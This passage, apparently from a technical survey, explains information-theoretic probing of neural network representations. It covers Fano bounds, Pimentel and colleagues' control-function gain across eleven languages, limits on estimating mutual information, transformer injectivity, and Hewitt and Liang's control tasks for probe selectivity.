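For a balanced yes/no property, K − 1 is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so 90% accuracy gives a bound of 1 − h(0.1) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. All four lion probes get this bound, including the overconfident one whose cross-entropy gave no useful bound, because the inequality uses only the probes' answers, not their probabilities.

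Hewitt and Liang's multilayer probe on ELMo chose among 45 tags with 97.3% accuracy. Here e is 0.027, so the remaining uncertainty is at most

h(0.027) + 0.027 log₂ 44 = 0.179 + 0.147 = 0.33 bits

To convert this to information, we subtract it from the entropy of the tags in the text. That entropy is below the maximum of log₂ 45 = 5.49 bits because some tags are much more common than others.

Fano's inequality is often loose. Pimentel and colleagues' English probes choose among 16 tags, and we can compare both methods on them:

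| Vectors | Accuracy | Uncertainty left, by Fano (at most) | Uncertainty left, by cross-entropy (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 95% | 0.48 bits | 0.23 bits |
| fastText | 90% | 0.86 bits | 0.39 bits |

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) applies the inequality to the answers of language models and divides the gap between the bound and the information in an answer into two parts. The first arises when error rates differ between answers. If a tagger is almost always right when it answers "punctuation" and often wrong when it answers "adjective", the answer also indicates how far to trust it. The second arises when some confusions are more likely than others. For example, a token wrongly tagged "noun" is more likely to be a proper noun than a comma. The bound is exact only if neither occurs. For a probe there is a further loss, because its single answer discards whatever else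 R reveals about T, including how close the second choice was.

### Unbalanced classes

The entropy term H(T) in these bounds corrects for unbalanced labels, which inflate accuracy. When only one photograph in ten contains a lion, a probe can reach 90% accuracy by always answering "no lion", and the lower bound on mutual information at that accuracy is 0.469 − 0.469 = 0 bits. On balanced photographs, the bound at 90% accuracy is 0.531 bits. At 95% accuracy, the bound is 0.183 bits for the unbalanced photographs and 0.714 bits for the balanced ones.

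*A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) reports the estimated mutual information divided by the entropy H(T). On this scale, 95% accuracy corresponds to 39% of the available information in the unbalanced case and 71% in the balanced case.

Accuracy can also miss information that an activation carries. Suppose again that one photograph in ten contains a lion, and that an activation is high for a fifth of the photographs. A lion appears in 40% of those and in 2.5% of the rest. "No lion" is the better guess either way, so even the best probe has 90% accuracy, the same as one that ignores the activation. But the mutual information is 0.14 bits, or 30% of H(T), which a calibrated probe's cross-entropy would reflect.

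### The eleven-language experiment

A lower bound on I(T;R) does not show how much of the information is trivial. Most English words are nearly always the same part of speech, so a vector that recorded only the word would already carry most of the 3.61 bits. Pimentel and colleagues introduced control functions to measure how much information BERT adds by using the surrounding sentence, partly because they object to the way Hewitt and Liang's control tasks penalise memorising.

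A control function c transforms the representation and keeps the labels as they are. The one that matters here maps BERT's vector for a word in its sentence back to the word itself, and then replaces the word with a fixed vector that is the same in every sentence. Such a function exists if BERT never produces the same vector for two different words or contexts, which is a mild assumption. By the data-processing inequality c(R) cannot carry more information about T than R does, and the difference is the gain:

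G = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R) ≥ 0

The gain equals I(T;R | c(R)), the information about T that R adds to c(R). One estimates it by training one probe on R and another on c(R), then taking the difference between their cross-entropies. *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* (2026), which proposes a way to pass hidden activations between language models, uses the same kind of difference to estimate what the activations add to a model's output.

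Pimentel and colleagues used multilingual BERT and sentences in eleven languages, with parts of speech annotated by linguists. Their fixed vectors came from fastText, which has a set of word embeddings for each language and draws on the character sequences within words. For each estimate, they trained 50 multilayer probes with randomly chosen depth, width and dropout (a method of reducing overfitting). They kept the probe with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data and measured its cross-entropy on separate test data. All entropies in the table are in bits.

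| Language | Training words | Test words | H(T) | Left with BERT | Left with fastText | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | 24,335 | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 173,906 | 3.33 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| English | 203,762 | 24,958 | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 21,078 | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | 11,779 | 3.24 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 |
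| Korean | 295,899 | 28,234 | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 412 | 3.17 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 1,988 | 3.15 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 721 | 2.73 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 10,023 | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 14,806 | 3.23 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

(Because of rounding, the gain can differ by 0.01 from the difference between the two columns before it.)

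The probes on BERT account for at least 76% of H(T), the uncertainty about parts of speech, in all eleven languages. BERT beats fastText in only five of them, and by less than 9% of H(T). Pimentel and colleagues infer that the word alone supplies most of the information needed for this task, and that part of speech is therefore a poor test of how BERT uses context.

They repeated the experiment with dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two linked words, such as subject or object. These labels depend more on context, and BERT did better than fastText in all eleven languages. The gain was largest in English, where uncertainty about the label fell from 4.48 bits to 0.45 with BERT and to 1.00 with fastText. In Turkish, the gain was only 0.05 bits.

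As a further control, they gave each word an arbitrary vector and let training adjust it. BERT's gain over these vectors on parts of speech ranged from 0.22 bits in Urdu to 0.99 bits in Tamil. The vectors contain nothing useful about words missing from the training data, so part of the gain comes from BERT's handling of those words rather than from its use of context.

### Why an estimated gain can be negative

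The true gain cannot be negative, yet the estimate for Turkish is −0.13 bits. The reason is that each cross-entropy exceeds the true conditional entropy by its own KL penalty, and subtracting one from the other doesn't cancel the penalties:

estimated gain = true gain − (penalty of the BERT probe) + (penalty of the fastText probe)

In Turkish, the BERT probe's penalty must therefore be at least 0.13 bits larger than the fastText probe's. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to limited training data. In theory, a probe can recover the word from BERT's vector and then do whatever the fastText probe does, but it would have to learn to do this from examples, whereas the fastText probe receives the word's vector directly. Small training sets can't be the whole explanation, though, because the gain is positive in Marathi with about 3,000 training words and negative in Finnish with more than 160,000.

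Giving a single probe both vectors would make the comparison fairer. *Principled Thoughts for Latent Recursive LLM Systems* relies on this design. A probe can ignore an additional input, so at its optimum it cannot do worse than a probe without that input. A probe trained on limited data may still fail to ignore it.

The positive gains are no more reliable than the negative ones. If the fastText probe has the larger penalty, the estimate overstates what BERT adds. A single probe gives a lower bound on mutual information, but subtracting one lower bound from another doesn't give a bound on the difference, so the estimated gain of 0.16 bits for English could be above or below the true gain.

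Pimentel and Cotterell, who co-wrote the paper, later treated this as a fault in the framework. In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), they point out that mutual information assumes knowledge of the true probabilities, which a probe trained on finite data does not have. They instead measure the cross-entropy of a learner's predictions without R, minus its cross-entropy with R. This quantity depends on the data seen so far, can be negative, and can increase when the input is processed.

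Their example has two independent variables, which carry no information about each other, and a learner that wrongly assumes at first that they tend to match. With two equally likely classes, the learner's predictions have a cross-entropy of 1 bit before it sees the second variable. Afterwards it gives the matching class a probability of 2/3 but is right only half the time, so its cross-entropy rises by 0.085 bits, to ½ × 0.585 + ½ × 1.585 = 1.085 bits. They found the same effect in real probes. With very little training data, a probe given BERT's vectors predicted worse than one that used only the label frequencies. If the probe's family includes the true distribution, then under standard conditions the new quantity approaches I(T;R) as the data grow.

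### What the bound requires of the data

The bound uses the probe's expected cross-entropy on new examples, so the researcher must estimate that cross-entropy on examples not used in training. A probe that has memorised its training labels has a cross-entropy near zero on them, so the formula would give a lower bound near H(T) even if the labels were random. *Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) bounds this effect for random yes/no labels. If the probe's parameters can store P bits and there are N training examples, its training accuracy can exceed 50% by at most an amount proportional to √(P/N).

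This offers little protection for the multilayer probes in common use, at least if we count every parameter at full precision. Hewitt and Liang's default probe has 1,070,045 parameters, which could store 34 million bits at 32 bits each. The 950,028 training labels, from 45 classes, contain at most 5.2 million bits. Held-out data are therefore essential, and choosing among 50 probes requires a third dataset, because the best of 50 results on the test data would be partly due to luck.

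With a proper test set, overfitting makes the bound looser but does not invalidate it. An overfitted probe has a high cross-entropy on new examples, which lowers the bound. More training data brings the bound closer to I(T;R), and a larger test set makes it more reliable.

*On the data requirements of probing* tries to calculate how much training data is enough. It concludes that with 65,536 examples and vectors of 4,096 activations, a trained linear probe's accuracy is almost certainly within 0.039 of the best any such probe could reach. But it counts 2³² × 4,097 possible probes, when 4,097 weights with 2³² possible values each give (2³²)⁴⁰⁹⁷. The correct count gives a margin of 1.67, which guarantees nothing because accuracy is always between 0 and 1.

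The sampling error on test data is easier to control. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, give a standard interval. If the loss on a single example never exceeds F, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average over N independent test examples lies within

F √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

of the true cross-entropy. A researcher can set F by never letting the probe give a label a probability below 1 in 1,000, which makes F about 10 bits. At 95% confidence the margin is then 0.09 bits for the 24,958 English test words and 0.67 bits for the 412 Marathi ones. This interval allows for the worst case, and the actual error is probably smaller, although words from the same sentence are not independent, which works in the other direction. Even so, an estimated gain of 0.14 bits in Marathi is weak evidence that BERT adds anything there.

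H(T) is also an estimate. Pimentel and colleagues calculated it from the frequencies of the tags, a method that tends to give too low a value when data are scarce. With 16 tags and 200,000 words the error is negligible, and an underestimate only makes the lower bound on mutual information more conservative. The method fails badly when there are many possible values. When it is used to estimate the uncertainty about a tag given the word, it treats every word that occurs once as unambiguous, and Pimentel and colleagues warn against relying on those figures.

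McAllester and Stratos prove that this difficulty is unavoidable for large amounts of information. They consider any method that takes N samples of two variables and returns a lower bound on their mutual information that is correct with 99% probability, whatever the distribution. Given at least 50 samples, such a method will, with at least 96% probability, return no more than

2 ln N + 5 nats

where a nat is about 1.44 bits. For a million samples the limit is 47 bits, and certifying 100 bits would take about 90 trillion.

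The proof resembles the birthday problem. If someone draws N samples from 100N² equally likely values, the chance that any value occurs twice is only about 1 in 200. A sample with no repeats looks just like one from a source with infinitely many values, so no method can safely conclude that the entropy is much more than the logarithm of N². Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so the same limit applies to any certified lower bound on it.

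This limit hardly affects probes for ordinary properties, because with 16 or 45 tags H(T) is already far below it. It does affect attempts to measure I(X;R) itself, which may be hundreds of bits or more for sentences or photographs. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026), which estimates such quantities for language models, acknowledges that most methods underestimate the entropy of a space of vectors. It uses its estimates only to compare models on the same data.

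McAllester and Stratos show that estimates without a guarantee can still be accurate. They estimated mutual information by subtracting one trained model's cross-entropy from another's. On artificial data with a true value of 106.3 nats, this gave 104.2, while a popular lower-bound method did not exceed 4.85. On pairs of related news articles, it gave 120 bits, and −2.4 bits after they shuffled the pairs, which should have brought the value close to zero.

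The limit applies only to methods that assume nothing about the distribution. A researcher who generates the inputs, for example as random strings of 100 bits, knows H(T) exactly and needs to estimate only the probe's cross-entropy. If a probe can reconstruct the strings from the activations, the researcher can show with an ordinary number of test examples that the mutual information is close to 100 bits.

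## Why mutual information does not show what the network has computed

If a probe can reconstruct random strings from a layer's activations, the layer has preserved the strings, but a layer that copied its input would pass the same test. Pimentel and colleagues, who define probing as estimating I(T;R), recognised that this is a problem for their definition. They prove in the same paper that, under one assumption, I(T;R) has the same value whatever the network has learned.

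### The invertibility argument

The assumption is that the network is injective, meaning that it never produces the same activations for two different inputs. Each R then comes from exactly one input X, so some function g recovers the input: g(R) = X. Nobody needs to be able to find g for the argument to work. Applying the data-processing inequality twice gives

I(T;X) ≥ I(T;R) ≥ I(T;g(R)) = I(T;X)

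The first step holds because the network computes R from X, and the second because g computes its output from R. Both ends are equal, so I(T;R) must equal I(T;X). This is true of every property T, and the proof assumes nothing about the network except that it is injective. Pimentel and colleagues describe their theorem as cynical. If probing means measuring I(T;R), then looking for syntax in BERT's vectors is pointless, because we know in advance that they contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does.

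The same reasoning applies to the gain, their measure of what BERT adds to the word alone. If BERT's vector for a word identifies the whole sentence, the true gain is I(T;X) − I(T;W), where W is the word, and neither term involves BERT. The 0.16 bits they found for English parts of speech would then estimate how much an English sentence reveals about a word's part of speech beyond the word itself. Any other model whose vectors identify the whole sentence would have the same true gain. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe provides insights about language and not about the representations.

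In the lion example, the pixels of a photograph already carry the full 1 bit, and so do the activations of an injective network with random weights. Researchers often use an untrained network as a baseline, but if they could measure I(T;R) exactly, trained and untrained injective networks would get the same value for every property.

Encrypted text is a more extreme case. Suppose someone encrypts each sentence as a single block, using a strong cipher and one fixed key. Different sentences have different encryptions, so the encrypted text carries as much information about grammar as the original. Yet a probe trained on encrypted sentences and their labels would learn almost nothing that helped it label new sentences. Mutual information doesn't reflect this difficulty because it depends on the true probability of each label given each encrypted sentence, and a decoder that could compute those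 probabilities would in effect have broken the cipher.

### Do language models keep different inputs apart?

Pimentel and colleagues assume that no two sentences share a vector. They argue that sharing is extremely unlikely, because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors. This makes the assumption plausible but does not prove it, because a network's vectors are not drawn at random. In ELMo's input layer, for example, a word has the same vector in every sentence.

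*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, a decoder-only transformer produces a different final-layer vector at the last token for every prompt up to the maximum length. Decoder-only transformers are language models that process text from left to right and predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The proof assumes that the initial weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, and that training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. The theorem does not cover BERT, which processes text in both directions.

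The proof considers two different prompts, s and s′, and the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the network's weights θ:

h(θ) = ‖R(s;θ) − R(s′;θ)‖²

The prompts collide when h(θ) is zero. Every component of the network must be real-analytic, which means that a power series gives its exact value near any point. This makes h real-analytic too, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, a polynomial in one variable that is not zero everywhere has finitely many roots, and a number drawn at random from a continuous distribution has zero probability of being one of them.

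To show that h is not zero everywhere, we only need one choice of weights where it is nonzero. If the prompts differ in their last token, we can choose weights that pass that token's embedding straight through the network. If they differ only earlier, an attention head can copy the first differing token to the last position. So the set of weights that make s and s′ collide has zero volume. Since there are finitely many pairs of prompts, the set of weights that make at least one pair collide also has zero volume.

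Nikolaou and colleagues show that training does not move the weights into this set. A gradient descent step is a real-analytic map which, except on a set with no volume, does not collapse a region of weights into one with no volume. The weights therefore still have a continuous distribution after any finite number of steps.

The requirement that components be real-analytic excludes ReLU. A unit that computes ReLU(wx) outputs 0 for both x = 1 and x = 2 whenever w is negative, so these inputs collide for half of all possible weights. Smooth activation functions such as GELU and tanh meet the requirement. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the result to individual layers and to training with Adam, which is more common than plain gradient descent. He notes that the theory does not cover gradient clipping or low-precision training, which are also common.

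Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions in trained models, with a distance of 0.000001 between two vectors as the threshold for a collision. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code, and compared the last-token vectors of every pair, about 5 billion in all. They found no collisions in any model or layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two vectors were 0.001 apart in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle layer and 0.620 in the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and appended every possible next token to each. For Gemma3-1B, this produced more than 343 billion pairs, again without a collision.

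These tests cover a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, so they support the theorem's relevance to real models but can't prove that no collision exists. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* also overstates how much storing the weights in fewer bits increases the smallest distance between vectors. It reports that the distance more than doubles, but its own figures for 4-bit weights show increases of about 79% in Llama-3.1-8B and 54% in Mistral-7B.

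*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that transformers are invertible only when their inputs are restricted to actual text. They are not invertible in the strict mathematical sense, because layers such as normalization map many vectors to the same output. An arbitrary input found by searching for one that reproduces a model's output need not resemble the original. The argument about probes still holds, because it concerns only inputs that the network actually receives.

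### Finite precision

Computers store activations with limited precision, which Pimentel and colleagues explicitly set aside. A vector of 4,096 activations at 16 bits each, as in Llama-3.1-8B, has at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values. Each token is one of about 128,000, or about 17 bits. There are therefore more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible vectors, so some prompts must produce the same vector. But almost all of those prompts are random strings of tokens that nobody would write, so the count is only weak evidence that ordinary prompts share vectors.

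von Strauss measured the effect of precision directly. On prompts from film reviews and web pages, he found no collisions at 16 bits in any of the Llama and Qwen models he tested, and none after he rounded the activations to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. (Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights, which leaves the activations free to take many more values.) The 4-bit test is harsh because the largest activation in a layer sets the size of the rounding steps for all the others, so one extreme value makes every step coarse.

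He also proves when rounding is safe. If the two closest vectors are a distance m apart, moving every vector by less than m/2 cannot make any two coincide. Rounding to steps of size δ moves each activation by at most δ/2, and hence a vector of d activations by at most √d δ/2. Collisions are therefore impossible if

δ < m/√d

For 4,096 activations, the step must be smaller than 1/64 of the smallest distance.

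A few collisions hardly weaken the invertibility argument anyway. The information about T that the activations lose is

I(T;X) − I(T;R) = I(T;X | R) ≤ H(X | R)

so it can't exceed the uncertainty about the input that remains once R is known. Suppose a set of 100,000 equally likely prompts contained 1,713 colliding pairs. The average uncertainty about which prompt produced a given vector would then be at most 0.034 bits, compared with 16.6 bits before seeing the vector. No property of those prompts could lose more than 0.034 bits.

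### One vector or the whole sequence

Most probes for words read a single token's vector, and in a decoder-only model that vector depends only on the text up to that token. Pimentel and colleagues use "love is blind" to show that a word's part of speech depends on its context. BERT processes the whole sentence, so its vector for "love" can reflect the words that follow. A decoder-only model computes its vector for "love" without using "is blind", so the vector can't indicate whether "love" is a noun or a verb in the full sentence. Here I(T;R) is lower than I(T;X), but it still does not measure what the model learned. If the vector identifies the text so far, I(T;R) equals the information about T in that text, which is the same for every injective left-to-right model.

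Recovering the text in practice is also much easier from the whole sequence than from one vector. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm, SipIt, that uses a layer's vectors at every position. It runs the network on possible first tokens until one reproduces the first vector, keeps that token, and repeats this for each later position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SipIt recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took more than an hour per prompt. In principle the last vector alone also determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

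SipIt contains a full copy of the network and tests its guesses by running it, so it never needs to learn how the activations encode the text, whereas a multilayer probe must learn this from labelled examples alone. SipIt's success therefore does not mean that a probe could recover the text, or any property that depends on the text in a complicated way.

Some networks and procedures do discard information. Alain and Bengio's pooling, for example, reduced each photograph to three numbers at the input, and many photographs share the same three. In such cases I(T;R) can be lower than I(T;X), and the difference is the information about T that the network or the pooling has discarded. A probe alone can't establish this loss, because it gives only a lower bound on I(T;R). To show that information is gone, a researcher needs an upper bound, which could come, for example, from finding inputs with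 different labels and identical activations.

### Why linear-probe curves peak in the middle

The mutual information I(T;R) between T and a complete layer R cannot increase with depth. In an injective network it cannot decrease either, so it is the same at every layer. Linear probe accuracy, however, often peaks in the middle layers.

For example, let a and b be independent random bits and T their exclusive-or. Suppose a network stores a and b in its first layer, replaces b with T in the second, and recovers b from a and T in the third.

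| Layer | Activations | True information about T | Best bound from a linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 2 | a, T | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 3 | a, b | 1 bit | 0 bits |

No layer gains or loses any information. A linear probe for b would give the opposite curve, with 1 bit in the outer layers and none in the middle, because b is the exclusive-or of a and T. Where the curve peaks therefore depends on the property being probed as well as on the network.

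Choi and colleagues explain the peak in similar terms. Because the linear probe gives a lower bound, each layer's estimate is the true information minus the probe's shortfall. In their account, deeper layers make the classes easier to separate with a flat boundary, which shrinks the shortfall, while the true information stays level or declines. The estimate rises as long as the shortfall shrinks by more than the true information declines.

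They also relate the shortfall to the width of the gap between two classes. Consider a balanced yes/no property, and suppose that on every example the probe's score for the correct answer exceeds its score for the wrong one by at least d. The softmax then gives the correct answer a probability of at least 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), so the loss is at most

ln(1 + e⁻ᵈ) < e⁻ᵈ nats

With d = 5, the estimate is within 0.007 nats (about 0.01 bits) of the true information. In theory, any gap in the activations is enough, because a probe can widen the difference in scores by multiplying all its weights by a large number. In practice, the size of the gap matters because training stops after a limited number of steps.

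If every layer preserves the input, the shortfall accounts for the entire shape of the curve, including the fall after the peak. The same applies when comparing two injective networks, or a trained network with an untrained one. Their true mutual information is equal, so any difference between the probes' estimates, and anything it reveals about the networks, comes from the average KL divergence, which the mutual-information reading treats as estimation error.

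A more powerful probe does not necessarily give similar estimates at every layer. The estimates that Choi and colleagues obtained by fine-tuning dropped steeply near the end of the network. Their probe consisted of the layers after the one under study, so it had fewer layers when they studied a deeper one, and the drop partly reflects this reduced capacity.

The data-processing inequality implies that a complete layer cannot hold more information than the layer before it, but this limit does not apply when researchers probe only part of a layer. BERT computes each word's vector from the vectors of all the words in the previous layer, so one word's vector can gain information about its grammatical role from its neighbours. The information in the complete layer has not increased, but some of it has moved into the vector being probed. The limit also does not apply to the averaged vectors that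 Choi and colleagues probed. They averaged the speech model's vectors over the length of each recording, and the average at one layer is not a function of the average at the layer before. The true information in the averaged vectors could therefore rise with depth, and some of the peak in their linear curve may reflect that rise.

Pimentel and colleagues accept that BERT may make syntax easier to extract, even though it cannot add information about syntax. They recommend that researchers study ease of extraction but don't define it. They also warn that it is harder to determine than the number of layers in a probe. Usable information, which limits the decoder to a stated family of probes, is one attempt at a definition.

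### The information about the input

Mutual information with the input, I(X;R), is an even less informative summary of a network. Since a deterministic network has no randomness of its own, knowing X leaves no uncertainty about R:

I(X;R) = H(R) − H(R | X) = H(R)

If the inputs are discrete and the network is injective, H(R) equals H(X), the entropy of the inputs, so it depends only on the prompts. For 100,000 different and equally likely prompts, it is 16.6 bits in every layer of every injective model, before and after training.

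With continuous inputs, I(X;R) can be infinite. Let X be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and let R = X. The first binary digit of R gives 1 bit about X, the second gives another, and so on without end. I(X;R) is also infinite if R = 2X or R = tanh(X), because X can still be recovered exactly. The hundredth decimal digit of X contributes as much to I(X;R) as the first, though no later layer could use a difference that small.

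Researchers can get a finite value for the mutual information by sorting the activations into bins, but the result depends on the bins. Suppose X is uniform between −1 and 1, a unit computes R = tanh(wX), and we sort R into ten equal bins between −1 and 1. The information that the bin gives about X is 2.98 bits for w = 1, 1.71 bits for w = 10 and 1.11 bits for w = 100. It falls because a larger weight pushes more of the activations into the two outermost bins. The unit discards no information at any of these weights, since X can be recovered exactly from R.

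This effect was central to a dispute about whether networks compress their inputs during training. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in 2017 that the binned estimate of I(X;R) rose and then fell as small tanh networks trained, and they interpreted the fall as the networks forgetting irrelevant details. Saxe and colleagues found in 2018 that the fall generally disappeared when they replaced tanh with ReLU, which does not level off for large positive inputs. Goldfeld and colleagues argued in 2019 that the true I(X;R) in these deterministic networks is either constant or infinite, so it cannot show compression. They argued that the binned estimate tracks how tightly the activations cluster.

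## How a flexible probe can learn the task itself

Since mutual information does not show what a network has computed, researchers have looked for other ways to tell how much of a score is due to the probe rather than the network. A multilayer probe trained on a million labelled examples can learn much of a task such as part-of-speech tagging by itself.

### Memorising, combining and using correlates

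If the activations identify the current word, a probe can memorise that word's usual tag from the training labels. A probe can also combine simpler features that the network stores separately, as a multilayer probe does when it computes the exclusive-or of two stored bits. Or it can use something that tends to accompany the property in one dataset. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with such a case, in which probes separate successful from failed hidden states taken from a model's step-by-step reasoning. A probe could score well just by inferring a state's position in the reasoning and predicting the usual success rate there.

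Testing on held-out examples always catches a probe that has memorised individual training examples, but it catches word-by-word memorising only if the test words are also new. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes language models for the number of characters in words, keeps every test word out of the training data and argues that this makes memorising impossible. This does rule out memorising whole words, but the test words are new combinations of tokens. If the activations record which tokens a word contains, a linear probe could learn a character count for each familiar token and add the counts up.

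No choice of test data can reveal that a probe is combining features, because a probe that has learned to compute exclusive-or is also right on new inputs. A probe that relies on a correlate of the property also passes held-out testing if the correlation holds in the test data. To detect this, the researcher needs examples where the correlate doesn't predict the property, such as successful and failed states at the same position.

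### Random labels for word types

Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise. They assigned each distinct word in the vocabulary (a word type) one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with probabilities matching how often each tag occurs in real text. If "run" drew the adverb tag, they labelled every "run" in the training and test sentences as an adverb, whatever the context. They then trained a new probe of the same design on the same ELMo vectors with these labels.

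ELMo cannot have learned tags that were assigned to words at random after its training. To predict them, the probe has to identify each word from its vector and memorize the word's tag. Its highest expected accuracy is the share of test words that also occur in the probe's training data, plus lucky guesses on the rest. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this random-tag control task.

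The table shows their results, in per cent, for ELMo's first layer on the Penn Treebank's development sentences. The default probes have no dropout, and the multilayer ones have 1,000 units in each hidden layer.

| Probe | Setting | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Default | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | Default | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | Default | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
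| Linear | Dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| One hidden layer | Dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Two hidden layers | Dropout | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 |
| Linear | Rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer | 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers | 10 units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

(Because of rounding, selectivity can differ by 0.1 from the difference between the two columns before it.)

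Adding a hidden layer to the default linear probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags, to 97.3%, and by 21.6 points on random ones, to 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe's greater expressive power may explain its small gain on the real task. The result on random tags shows that the multilayer probe could have achieved most of its 97.3% accuracy on real tags by memorising, but does not prove that it did. The linear probe also learned random tags for words that make up 71.2% of the text, probably in part because a few hundred common words account for a large share of any English text.

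### What makes a probe more selective

Hewitt and Liang tried six ways of restricting their probes, and narrowing the hidden layer worked best for parts of speech. The probe with one hidden layer lost 0.1 points on real tags and 12.2 on random ones when it had 10 hidden units instead of 1,000. They used the equivalent restriction for the linear probe, a weight matrix of rank 10, so all 45 scores are combinations of the same 10 weighted sums.

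The number of parameters is a poor guide to how much a probe can memorise. The multilayer probe with 10 units has less than a quarter as many as the full linear probe, yet it did better on random tags, 80.6% against 71.2%. (One sentence in the paper gives the multilayer probe 45 units instead of 10, which would make the two probes about the same size.)

Training on 4,000 or 400 sentences instead of 39,832 also made the part-of-speech probes more selective. A general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of words and their tags, because a probe can memorise a word's tag only if that word appears in the training data. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, helped at some strengths, but Hewitt and Liang say it is unclear in advance which strength to use. Stopping training early had little effect on the selectivity of the part-of-speech probes.

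Dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, was the most popular way to restrict probes at the time. At a rate of 0.4, it made the multilayer part-of-speech probes slightly less selective. Researchers use dropout to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, which is a sign of overfitting, but a probe can memorise each word's label without producing such a gap when the same words appear in both sets.

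In a harder task, the probe had to find each word's parent in the sentence's parse tree. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three rules for choosing the parent: always the word itself, always the first word of the sentence, or always the last. They replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores a pair of words by a weighted sum of products of their activations. The last two columns give the selectivity with dropout and with settings they picked by hand for each probe.

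| Probe | Real parents | Control rules | Selectivity | With dropout | With picked settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 16.7 | 7.9 |
| One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 6.2 |
| Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

(The paper's text gives 16.7 as the bilinear probe's default selectivity, but its table shows that this is the figure with dropout.)

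Dropout clearly helped the bilinear probe here, so dropout's failure mostly concerns multilayer probes. With the chosen settings, the multilayer probe with two hidden layers was still more accurate on real parents than the bilinear probe (92.8% against 91.0%), but the one with a single hidden layer was not (90.5%). Hewitt and Liang nevertheless recommend considering a multilayer probe for this task, because a bilinear probe seems unable to extract some information about syntax.

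The negative value for one hidden layer means the random rules were easier to learn than the real trees. Remembering one of three rules takes at most 1.58 bits per word type, while remembering one of 45 tags takes up to 5.49 bits. Selectivity therefore depends on how hard the control task is, so a selectivity of 6.6 for parents is not comparable with 26.0 for tags.

### What random labels leave out

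A control task of this kind measures only a probe's ability to memorise. Its tags are random, so a probe cannot work them out by combining simpler features. A probe can therefore be highly selective and still compute the property from simpler features. Exclusive-or, for example, takes only two hidden units to compute, so narrowing the hidden layer to 10 units would not prevent it.

Hewitt and Liang may have found an example of their own probes combining separate signs. They trained ten multilayer and ten linear probes and compared their mistakes. The multilayer probes were better at telling whether a word before a noun was an adjective or another noun, as in "rental equipment". But they often tagged singular names that end in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural proper nouns. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the multilayer probe combined a sign that the word was plural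 with a sign that it was a name, but they did not test this explanation.

Researchers have since adapted control tasks to other shortcuts by changing what they randomise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses two controls for position. One gives all states at a position the same random label, much as Hewitt and Liang did with words. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so a control probe can still learn each position's success rate but not which states succeeded. The real probes beat this second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Position therefore can't account for their scores. However, a probe that detected easy questions would also beat this control, because the shuffling also breaks the link between question and label.

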